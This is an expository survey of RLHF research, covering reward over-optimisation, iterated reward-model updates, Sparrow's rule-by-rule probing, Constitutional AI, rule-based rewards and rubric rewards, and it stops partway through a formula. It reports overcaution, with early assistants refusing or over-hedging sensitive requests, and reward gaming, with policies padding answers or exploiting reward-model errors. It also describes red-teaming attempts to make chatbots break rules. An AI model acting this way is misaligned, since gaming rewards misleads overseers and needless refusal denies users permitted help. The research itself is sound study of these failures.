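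Using real raters, Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence for their suspicion that two reward models with the same error on unseen comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whether their accuracy came from size or from data.

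The larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more than the smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising the gold score at any given divergence, so designers could have got much the same result by ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding about the penalty might depend heavily on their training settings.

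Random noise in the proxy's score can't fully explain why the gold score falls rather than levelling off. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus random noise. The highest-scoring answers are then partly good and partly lucky. If quality and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, half of each gain in the proxy's score is real on average, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but never fall. Something else must also contribute to the fall, such as systematic errors that the policy can exploit.

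The experiment's main weakness is the gold model, which imitated human judgment imperfectly and belonged to the same family of models as the proxies. If both gave higher scores for length alone, the gold score would not reveal the problem. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, unlike people. The results show how a proxy fails to match another reward model, so a designer can't use the coefficients to predict when real users will start to dislike a policy.

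### The curve since 2022

Methods such as DPO follow a similar curve even though they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO-style training with GPT-4 in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the share of comparisons that the models won, with half the error of a simpler curve. Correcting for length during training did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

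Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a new law that includes the amount of preference data, for which the 2022 study found no clean trend. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. The law accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results and fits better than the alternatives they tried. Their results support the broad finding that performance levels off or declines past some point, but they too rely on a model in place of people.

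Over-optimisation remains a practical problem. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, attribute it to a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes. Retraining the whole reward model in every round takes too much computation, so they update only a small part of it and let the reward model use the policy's internal activations as well as the text. They report a 6.3% improvement in win rate on Reddit summaries, with little extra computation and no new human labels.

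The lack of new labels is also a reason for caution. In each round, the method trains the reward model to favour the answers it scored highest over those it scored lowest. If an answer came top because of a flaw in the reward model, such as giving extra credit for a plea for help, this training can strengthen the flaw.

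## A chat assistant updated every week

Anthropic collected new human judgments of its chat assistant roughly every week for about five weeks to keep its reward model up to date (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Raters talked to the newest versions of the assistant, and their choices helped train the next ones. The largest models had 52 billion parameters. The researchers also tested whether comparisons of newer models' answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of an older model's answers.

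### Two replies at every turn

A rater typed a request, such as a question or a document to edit, into a chat window, and the assistant returned two replies. The rater chose one, marked how strong the preference was, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Anthropic dropped those with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

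Anthropic checked its raters much less closely than OpenAI had checked the people who compared summaries. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would make up for the lack of filtering. The researchers looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They didn't select raters for agreeing with them, and when they later measured that agreement on about 320 comparisons, it was only about 63%.

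The more detailed instructions warned raters that the assistant often made things up. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs and the assistant replies $317. The instructions called this a terrible response, because the assistant had no way of knowing the price. They also told raters to be suspicious of web links, but raters often preferred replies with links that didn't work.

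### Helpful or harmless

Anthropic collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, raters asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they did red-teaming, deliberately trying to make the system misbehave, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. They then chose the *more harmful* reply, and the reward model learned to score it lower. The first dataset contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from red-teaming.

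A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. This is probably because people usually prefer the fuller answer when judging helpfulness, but prefer the less complete one when the request is for a robbery plan. Reward models trained on both kinds learned to handle both, and an uneven mixture affected larger models less. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model but by only 1.5% for the largest.

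Early policies did worse, giving the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive and recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A policy can score well on red-teaming prompts just by refusing, which is easier to learn than giving good help.

The way Anthropic collected the data made this worse. Raters chose the more harmful reply at each step, so red-teaming conversations became more harmful as they went on, and the comparisons rarely included a good answer to a harmful request. The researchers wanted something like a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains what is wrong with a request and perhaps talks the user out of it. The model could learn from the data what to avoid, but not how to respond in this way. The researchers partly fixed the problem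 by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have future raters choose the best reply instead of the worst.

### The weekly cycle and its test

In each round, Anthropic trained the best policy it could and let raters talk to it. It added their comparisons to all the earlier ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and used those to train new policies. This is iterated "online" training, although Anthropic trained new models in every round instead of continuing to train one model.

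The researchers had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and blamed a shortage of very good replies in the training data. A policy trained to get high scores should give raters more such replies to compare. But reinforcement learning also makes a policy's replies more alike, which leaves raters less to choose between. Anthropic therefore put several versions of the assistant into the chat window at once, which also let the researchers compare the versions.

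The weekly rounds added 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness. Anthropic had already collected 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons using best-of-$n$ sampling, usually with 16 replies. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first dataset, 70% from the best-of-$n$ dataset and 67% from the weekly rounds. As the replies improved, it became harder to predict which one raters would prefer.

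Raters clearly preferred the updated assistant to one trained without the weekly data. But the updated assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Anthropic ran a controlled test. It trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the first dataset, and another using the same number drawn equally from the first dataset, the best-of-$n$ dataset and the weekly rounds. It trained both only for helpfulness, with the same settings. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

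This is good evidence that comparisons of improving models are more useful than the same number of comparisons of the original model. It doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updates, because a third of the second dataset came from best-of-$n$ sampling. The raters also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought rater quality had probably improved, so some of the benefit may have come from better judgments.

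### Meta's five versions

Meta used a similar process on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that raters supplied more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches while Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model. Before each new version, Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's answers, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when it judges answers unlike those it was trained on.

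Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the safety score if designers had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Once an answer to a harmless request passed the safety threshold, more caution added nothing to its reward, which makes it harder for a policy to score well by refusing everything.

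Training that improved the model in one area sometimes made it worse in another. Meta trained the third version only on answers from the second, and it wrote worse rhyming poems than earlier versions. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported, without giving figures, that this solved the problem. Its researchers had noticed the decline in the poems by reading the model's outputs. Standard tests might not have revealed it. When given no worked examples, for instance, Anthropic's two larger assistants outperformed the original models on all but one standard test, but those tests covered subjects such as general knowledge and common sense, not poetry.

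Meta also checked each update while collecting training data. It had both the new model and the previous one write answers for the next round of comparisons, so raters' choices showed whether the new model was better. As another check, Meta scored the models with a separate reward model trained on public data. The two sets of scores had not diverged, and the researchers suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason.

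### Why a reward model needs new judgments

The argument for continuing to collect judgments is that a reward model is reliable for outputs similar to those it learned from, but training moves the policy away from those outputs. Optimisation then favours outputs that the reward model overrates. When people judge the new outputs, they reveal these errors, and designers can use the judgments to correct the reward model. The Pong player that learned to return the ball but not to win points is a small example of this whole process.

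Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put the first two claims into mathematical form. They consider how far a policy's average score can be from its true average reward, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their assumptions,

$$|\text{average score}-\text{average true reward}|\le C\sqrt{L}.$$

Here $L$ is the reward model's average squared error over its training distribution of outputs. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that one. It is 1 when the two are the same, and it grows when the policy often produces outputs that were rare in the training data. $C^2$ is the average, over the training distribution, of the squared ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under that distribution.

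Suppose that one style of answer made up 1% of the training data but makes up half of what the policy now writes, and that nothing else has changed. Then

$$C=\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{0.01}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.99}}\approx 5.$$

If $\sqrt{L}$ is 0.1, the average score could be wrong by as much as 0.5. If raters then judge more answers in the new style, until that style makes up a quarter of the training data, $C$ drops to about 1.15. If $\sqrt{L}$ stays at 0.1, the limit on the error drops to about 0.12.

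The formula gives only an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller. Designers can't calculate the limit from ordinary comparisons, because $L$ depends on the true reward. The formula doesn't prove that new judgments are always necessary, since a small enough $L$ can make up for a large $C$. This fits the Atari experiments in which some frozen reward models were good enough to train a new policy. But the limit no longer applies if the policy produces outputs that had no chance of appearing in the training data.

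#### Keeping the policy close

Anthropic's KL penalty was too small to keep the policy near the outputs that raters had already seen, so it did not remove the need for new judgments. Its weight was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was normally less than 0.1 points. A difference of 0.1 points moves a predicted preference only from 50% to about 52.5%. Bai and colleagues said that the penalty might have been completely unnecessary.

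A heavier penalty would keep $C$ smaller. But Tang and colleagues show that the penalty doesn't correct any of the reward model's errors, because it appears in both the learned objective and the true one and cancels when they compare the two. It can only keep the policy away from answers where the errors are larger, and some of those answers may be good.

Li, Oh and Li (2025) explain in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that ordinary online training may never show raters the best answer if the starting model is very unlikely to give it, because the policy finds new answers only through its own randomness. Other researchers had tried adding a bonus to the reward to encourage exploration, but Li and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty one common form of bonus leads to the same policies as no bonus. They propose a bonus that favours answers the starting model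 rarely gives, and report better results with it.

A KL penalty also can't stop the prompts from changing. Anthropic's reward model predicted much larger improvements than raters found, partly because the policy faced different conversations in training and in use. During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in conversations that other models had started. When raters tested it, the models under test wrote every reply, so the policy had to continue conversations unlike those it had trained on. The reward model gave these conversations considerably lower scores than it gave during training.

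#### Checking for errors that training exploits

Anthropic tested the claim that optimisation favours a reward model's errors by splitting its comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. It then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. For the 52-billion-parameter policy, the two reward models' scores were close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. Some of the policy's apparent improvement therefore depended on peculiarities of one half of the data.

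This check needs no new human judgments, but it can miss errors that both reward models share. Both might reward a dead link if raters in both halves tended to prefer replies with links. The models agree early in training, which also shows that some optimisation is possible before these errors do noticeable damage. Similarly, people's preference rises before it falls on the over-optimisation curves.

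Huang and colleagues found that the policy's internal activations tend to be more alike for two answers that people preferred, or two they rejected, than for one of each. Their method, which adapts the reward model without new judgments, raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points in tests on general conversation.

However, the upper bound that their theorem puts on the reward model's error has two parts, and using the policy's activations can reduce only one of them. The other part, which depends on the change in distribution, stays the same. The method may use existing information more effectively, but the activations can't provide information about a preference that no rater has expressed.

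### When new rounds reinforce an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, challenge the claim that judging new outputs corrects the reward model. Ordinary training treats the current reward model as fixed, but the policy writes the answers that the next reward model learns from, so training the policy also affects its future rewards. The researchers argue that ignoring this effect can make some errors worse over repeated rounds, a failure they call alignment collapse.

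They describe the process as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and takes into account how the other will respond. The policy moves first by producing answers, and the reward model responds by learning from people's judgments of them. Gauthier and colleagues work out what the policy would have to maximise to account for this response. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it is an effective reward

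$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\langle \bar g, I(x,y)\rangle .$$

The first term is the reward model's current score. In the second, $I(x,y)$ is the answer's influence, which is how the reward model's parameters would change if retraining gave that answer slightly more weight. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in which changing those parameters would raise the policy's average score. So the product is positive if giving the answer more weight would raise the policy's average score, and negative if it would lower it.

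The researchers first develop the theory for a simpler case in which the reward model learns each answer's true value, $U$, by minimising its squared error. The effective reward then becomes

$$\tilde r=r-k\,(r-U),$$

where $k$ measures how strongly a correction to this answer's score would affect the scores of the policy's answers overall. If $k$ is positive, an overrated answer loses some of its reward and an underrated answer gains some.

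Suppose a misleading answer scores 0.9 but is worth only 0.4, while an honest answer scores 0.7 and is worth 0.8. Ordinary training favours the misleading answer. If $k$ is 0.6 for both, the effective reward is 0.6 for the misleading answer and 0.76 for the honest one, so a policy trained on the effective reward would favour the honest answer. At $k=1$, the effective reward would equal the true value.

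Retraining should often fix the misleading answer's score anyway, because raters would judge the answer and the reward model would learn from their judgments. But in the researchers' small experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too limited to represent what people value.

A reward model might be able to measure length but not distinguish useful detail from padding. At first, longer answers contain more detail, so raters prefer them. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy starts to add padding. In the next round every answer is padded, but the longer ones still have slightly more detail, so raters reasonably choose them again and reinforce the reward for length. If one of the two answers being compared came from an earlier version of the policy, as in Meta's checks, raters could choose a short answer over a padded one, which would reveal the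 problem.

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimisation, which adds an approximation of the missing term to the policy's training. Calculating the term exactly would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model, so they estimate it from gradients. In a simple simulation with one useful feature and one irrelevant feature, ordinary repeated training moved away from the behaviour people wanted, while the new method reached it. The new method also produced better answers than ordinary repeated training in tests with a 1-billion-parameter language model.

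Their theory makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that each set of training data has a single best reward model, which isn't generally true of large neural networks. It also assumes that each reward model learns only from the current policy's answers. Anthropic and Meta kept their older comparisons, which may weaken the feedback loop. The paper therefore shows that repeated rounds can fail, but it doesn't show that they failed at either company. It also gives designers a reason to check new models against older ones as well as against the latest reward model.

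### Getting more from each judgment

Cost is a more practical objection. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated rounds effective but expensive and time-consuming, since people have to judge new outputs and designers have to retrain both models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind method using fewer than 20,000 human judgments matched the performance of ordinary offline training on 200,000.

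The offline version collected all its choices between answers written by the starting model, then trained a reward model and a policy. The new method updated both models after every 64 prompts. For each prompt, the current policy wrote 16 answers and the system chose two to compare. The next answers came from a policy that had already learned from the previous choices. Because the method updated the existing models in small steps, it also didn't have to train new ones in every round.

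The system chose which answers to compare using disagreement among several small scoring networks within the reward model. The studies of uncertain pairs described earlier mostly found little or no benefit over random choice, and Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on exploration at two to five times. The larger gain in their own study comes from the whole method, including the frequent updates, so it doesn't show that the choice of pairs alone is responsible.

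The researchers also made a small change to stop the policy from collapsing, because models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then became much worse. The training signal for an answer starts as the predicted probability that a rater prefers it to the other answer, minus one half. The researchers then add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. If the nudge were 0.05, an answer with a 70% chance of winning would get a signal of 0.25 instead of 0.20, and the other answer would get −0.15 instead of −0.20. This prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate, which could otherwise be used to delay it.

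In these experiments, all the raters' choices were simulated by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. The same model judged the finished policies, so a policy that learned the simulator's peculiarities would appear to have improved. The researchers chose a simulator much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy, hoping its choices would be as complex as people's. They deliberately left out some details needed to reproduce the results.

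The tenfold saving was measured within this simulation. The researchers also extrapolated their curves to predict a 1,000-fold saving, with 1 million choices under the new method matching 1 billion under offline training. The experiments used only 200,000 training prompts.

### When people want something different

Another reason to continue supervision is that designers change their minds about what they want and users start asking for different things. A reward model that perfectly reproduced last year's judgments would still reflect last year's aims. The formulas from Tang and colleagues and from Gauthier and colleagues don't cover this case, because both assume that the true reward stays the same.

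Meta's designers noticed that when a user asked their early models to reply briefly or play a public figure, the models tended to stop doing so after a few turns. So after the third version, they added training examples that taught the model to keep following such instructions throughout a conversation.

New uses don't always require new human judgments, though. Anthropic's raters had rarely asked for computer code, and many probably couldn't have judged it well. But when Anthropic applied the same training to a large model that had already learned to program, the model got slightly better at programming. The researchers thought the training had probably made it better at following instructions in general.

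Designers can also change some aims by editing a written rule instead of collecting thousands of comparisons, but they still have to decide what the rule should be and check its effects. For its harmlessness data, Anthropic needed to ask raters a different question. Comparisons in which raters chose the more harmful reply could teach the assistant very little about how to turn down a dangerous request well, even if raters made new comparisons every week.

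## Sparrow: feedback given rule by rule

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, an experimental chatbot that could look up evidence with Google. The researchers divided good behaviour into 23 written rules and had raters judge one rule at a time. This was a narrower question than the one Anthropic asked its raters, who chose the more harmful of two replies and mostly decided for themselves what "harmful" meant. The same label in Anthropic's data could therefore stand for an insult, a dangerous instruction or a false claim.

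Some rules banned threats, hateful comments and insults. Others dealt with potentially harmful advice, such as medical advice, or barred Sparrow from pretending to be a person. The designers drew on earlier research into the harms of language and consulted experts. OpenAI had already made feedback slightly more specific by asking InstructGPT's raters narrower questions.

### Trying to break one rule

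Raters gave two kinds of feedback. For the first, they picked the reply they liked most from several possible replies to the same message. Only some replies came with evidence from a web search, so the choices also showed when raters wanted evidence.

The second kind came from adversarial probing. A rater received one rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. If the rule was that Sparrow must not claim to be human, the rater might ask what it had eaten for breakfast. A reply that it had eaten pancakes would fail, however charming, because the rater was judging only whether Sparrow broke the rule.

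Probing produces far more examples of a rare fault than ordinary use does. If a fault appears in one of every 200 ordinary conversations, a thousand conversations would contain about five examples. If raters who try to provoke the fault succeed a quarter of the time, a thousand attempts would produce about 250 examples, along with about 750 replies without the fault under the same kind of pressure.

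The preference choices trained preference models, much as in earlier systems. The probing judgments trained a rule model, which reads a conversation together with the text of a rule and estimates whether Sparrow broke it. One model can therefore serve all the rules, and labels for one rule may help it judge a similar one. Reinforcement learning combined the two sources in a single reward:

$$R = R_{\text{pref}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule } i} - \text{penalties}.$$

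Here $R_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference score for a reply, $R_{\text{rule } i}$ is higher when the rule model predicts that the reply follows rule $i$, and $n$ is the number of rules. The penalties discourage long or badly formatted replies. Raters kept talking to and probing newer versions of Sparrow, and their judgments became additional training data.

### Fewer broken rules, more bias

After training, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The original model, which had instructions in its prompt but none of this training, broke rules roughly three times as often, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). That would be about a quarter of attempts. Sparrow did not improve on five of the 23 rules, and the 8% figure covers only harms that had a rule.

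Raters judged that Sparrow gave a plausible answer to factual questions and supported it with evidence 78% of the time, which DeepMind called a big improvement over its baseline models. An answer that meets both criteria can still be false, because a rater can confirm that a web page supports a claim without knowing whether the page is right. Sparrow also still made up facts at times.

Meanwhile, training made one kind of bias worse. Glaese and colleagues used BBQ, a test that includes questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text. A typical item describes an old and a young person in a phone shop and asks which of them found the phone confusing. On a scale where 0 means no leaning and 1 means always choosing the stereotype, the model's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10.

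Rule-by-rule feedback is badly suited to catching this bias. A single answer that picks the older person might be an unbiased guess. The bias becomes visible only when hundreds of answers are counted and the guesses lean one way, but Sparrow's raters judged single conversations. The designers found the problem by running a separate test.

### Changing one rule

If raters like a new version of an assistant less than the old one, somebody has to read the conversations and guess why. If raters manage to break the rule against medical advice more often than before, the designers already know what has gone wrong. They can ask for more attempts at that rule, add the judgments to the training data and probe the same rule again after the next round. The labels for the other 22 rules remain valid. (The label still covers a whole reply, so it doesn't locate the sentence that broke the rule.)

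Designers can also change how much each rule counts. Sparrow's formula gives every rule the same weight, $1/n$, but it would be simple to give each its own. A single preference score doesn't allow this, because it already combines accuracy, tone and safety in whatever proportions the raters used.

One rule's weight is easy to change without changing the others, but the behaviour it governs may be harder to change separately, because rules can conflict. Suppose one rule forbids medical advice and another requires the assistant to warn users who are in danger. A user writes that they have taken three times the maximum dose of a painkiller and feel fine. Telling them to go to hospital immediately breaks the first rule, while saying only that the assistant can't give medical advice breaks the second.

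Suppose the rule model gives the hospital reply 0.10 for the medical rule and 0.95 for the warning rule, and gives the refusal 0.95 and 0.10. This example uses invented numbers and omits the preference score to keep the sum short.

| Setting | "Go to hospital now" | "I can't give medical advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules have weight 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Medical rule has weight 2 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
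| Medical rule has weight 2 and allows emergency referrals | 2.75 | 2.00 |

With equal weights, the two replies tie. The designers then notice that the assistant has been recommending home remedies, so they double the weight of the medical rule. This reduces the reward for home remedies, but it also unintentionally teaches the assistant to refuse in an emergency. Rewriting the rule to permit emergency referrals raises the hospital reply's score on that rule to, say, 0.90, and the better reply wins.

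Even rewriting the rule takes some work. Raters marked emergency replies as violations under the old wording, so those labels now train the rule model to flag replies that the new wording allows. Designers would have to find those replies and have raters judge them again.

### A model applies the principles

Sparrow's designers wrote the rules, and people judged whether each probing attempt had succeeded. In December 2022, a group at Anthropic, including many of the researchers behind its weekly-updated assistant, had a model judge harm instead. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels identifying harmful replies. They called their list of written principles a constitution.

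The first stage began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which would answer almost anything. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then used a prewritten prompt to have it identify what was harmful about that answer, and it wrote that hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. Prompted again to rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea. The system repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the revised answers, so that reinforcement learning would start from a policy that already gave acceptable ones.

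In the second stage, that model wrote pairs of replies to harmful prompts. A feedback model chose between the replies in each pair using one principle, again drawn at random from 16. One principle was to choose the reply "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The rest of the stage was ordinary RLHF.

Each label recorded how strongly the feedback model preferred one option to the other. If the model gave a probability of 0.6 to the letter A and 0.2 to the letter B, the label was $0.6/(0.6+0.2)$, a 75% preference for A. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, between the two scores. These graded labels worked much better than recording every choice as all or nothing.

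When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it identified the better reply more often, but it almost always gave its choice a probability near 100%. A probability of 99% implies a gap of 4.6 points between the two replies' scores. Assistants trained on such labels gave more extreme replies, so the researchers capped every preference at 60%, which implies a gap of only 0.4. This cap removes most of the difference between obvious and close cases, but it gave better results than a cap of 80%.

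The feedback model labelled the 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but people still supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. They also wrote the principles, the worked examples of the feedback model's task, and 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.

To test the results, raters talked to two models at a time and chose between their replies. In about 18,000 such choices across 24 versions of the models, the assistant trained with AI feedback was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than one trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also almost never evasive. It explained its objections to harmful requests, which was a goal the earlier project hadn't met.

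The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method. Bai and colleagues told the raters to prefer a reply that explains itself over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels came from an earlier period, when raters had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion, so the older assistant was trained on a different standard from the one used in the test. The experiment can't show whether AI labels are better than human ones collected under the same instructions. But it shows that designers could change the standard by rewriting a few sentences and having a model relabel the data, whereas the earlier method would have needed tens of thousands of new human judgments.

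### Rules with weights

OpenAI had a similar reason to stop relying on raters for safety judgments. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some raters preferred replies to messages about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number. The instructions hadn't mentioned that the number would be no use to people in other countries. Correcting data like this means writing better instructions and paying for new labels.

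Good instructions for raters already resemble a formula. In a simplified example from the paper, raters give a score from 1 to 7 to each reply to a request that the assistant should refuse. A reply that briefly apologizes and says the assistant can't help gets a 7. Each undesirable quality, such as a judgmental tone, lowers the score by one point, and a reply that contains the forbidden content gets a 1. A rater who follows the instructions and gives a 6 has noticed exactly what was wrong, but the score doesn't show what it was.

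Mu and colleagues kept the parts separate. They turned the rules into short statements that are true or false of a reply, such as that it apologises or that it is judgmental, and had a language model estimate how likely each one was to be true. A small reward function gives each statement a weight and adds them up. The result joins the score from an ordinary reward model trained only for helpfulness:

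$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the estimate for statement $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights come from fitting the function to example replies, mostly synthetic, ranked as the rules require. People decide which requests the assistant should refuse and how, write the statements, and label a small set of replies to check the model that produces the estimates.

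The researchers compared this method with training on human safety labels. They gave each a combined score for avoiding unsafe replies and needless refusals, with 100 as the best possible result. The rule-based method scored 97.1 and the human-feedback baseline 91.7. An assistant can't score well by refusing everything. But the score is based on OpenAI's own policy on what to refuse, so it can't reveal a mistake in that policy.

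### A marking scheme for every question

Safety rules apply to many conversations, but a good answer about chest pain has little in common with a good answer about tax. In 2025 researchers began giving each prompt its own rubric, a list of criteria like an examiner's marking scheme. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an answer $\hat y$ to a prompt $x$ the reward

$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

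where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Take an invented rubric for a question about chest pain: recommending urgent care is worth 5 points, asking about other symptoms 3, and using plain language 1. An answer that meets the first and third criteria gets 6/9, or 0.67. With a single criterion that checks whether the answer matches a known solution, the formula becomes an ordinary verifiable reward. A rubric extends that kind of training to questions with no single right answer.

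For much of this training, a language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, so the rubrics drew on the experts' knowledge only indirectly. The researchers tested the medical model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors. It scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a single overall grade from a judging model. This suggests that the separate criteria helped, since a model did the judging in both cases. But HealthBench also uses a model to check answers against a rubric, so a policy that had learned to satisfy such a judge without giving better advice might also score well.

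Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) involve experts more directly. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, they use feedback from subject-matter experts to shape rubrics for training agents. In such a system, a specialist can spend an hour describing what good work must contain, and a model can apply those criteria to thousands of attempts. Under ordinary RLHF, the specialist would spend that hour making a few dozen comparisons without giving reasons.

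### Harms without a rule

One objection to rule-by-rule feedback is that people can write rules only for problems they have thought of. Zuccarelli, an outside critic quoted in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, said that a rule might hold in most cases but miss rarer and perhaps sensitive ones. Sparrow provides a little evidence for this. When Glaese and colleagues looked for new kinds of harm, they found 19 clearly harmful dialogues, most of which broke an existing rule, but a few showed harms that the rules hadn't covered. Raters giving an overall preference can still vote against a reply they dislike for a reason nobody listed, which is a good argument for keeping a preference score in the reward, as Sparrow did.

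Models also make mistakes when they apply rules. The critiques in Constitutional AI were often inaccurate or exaggerated, although the revised answers were still generally less harmful. These mistakes may do more damage than those of human raters, because one model may misread a principle the same way 100,000 times, while a hundred people will probably misread it in different ways and some of their errors will cancel out. Reinforcement learning is very good at finding consistent errors like the model's.

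Anthropic saw a similar problem. After too much training, its assistant became overly harsh in response to harmful prompts or added the same comforting phrases to most replies. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it explained why the idea is false, then added a reassurance that none of its principles called for: "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

The researchers read the replies, saw the pattern and rewrote some principles to discourage choosing accusatory or excessive responses. The behaviour seemed to improve, though they give no measurement. People usually answer both objections this way, by checking a sample of what the model does and revising the rules when they find a fault. This works best for common faults. If a model misapplies a rule in 1% of its judgments, an auditor who reads 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.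 If the fault affects one judgment in 10,000, the chance is only 3%. Finding rare faults takes something more like Sparrow's probing, where people go looking for them, but people can only look for faults that someone already suspects.

A check on the final answer to a mathematical problem is a rubric with one criterion, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning gets full marks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes later work that added criteria to penalise such reasoning. It also describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. These results show that rubrics can add information to a reward, but not how often people need to audit the model that applies them.

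Some researchers want to remove people from this work as well. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) argues that human supervision is expensive and may stop being informative once a model matches its supervisors. It defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation or correction, which would exclude the audits just described. The argument is strongest when the aim is settled but answers are hard to judge. It is weaker when a rule turns out to forbid something its writers wanted, as in the painkiller example. A more capable model might notice that the rules conflict, but someone would still have to decide which one takes priority.

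Such decisions will become more common if the lists of rules grow. Irving, one of Sparrow's researchers, told VentureBeat that the long-term goal was to use many more rules, probably in a hierarchy with general rules at the top and detailed ones below. Sparrow's 23 rules form 253 pairs that could in principle conflict, and a hundred rules would form 4,950, too many for a designer to work through one at a time.

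## Marking the sentence that is wrong

Sparrow's raters could record which rule a reply broke, but not which sentence broke it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had raters highlight the faulty words. Unlike ordinary RLHF, their method rewards the policy after each segment of its answer instead of once at the end, and it uses a separate reward model for each kind of error.

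### Three reward models for one answer

In the main experiment, the policy answered factual questions using Wikipedia passages. One reward model scored each sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons) for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. Another scored each sentence for claims that the passages contradicted or didn't support. Both gave +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one. A third model scored the completeness of the whole answer, because people can't highlight information that is missing from it.

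A language model writes one token at a time, so the formula gives a reward for each token $t$:

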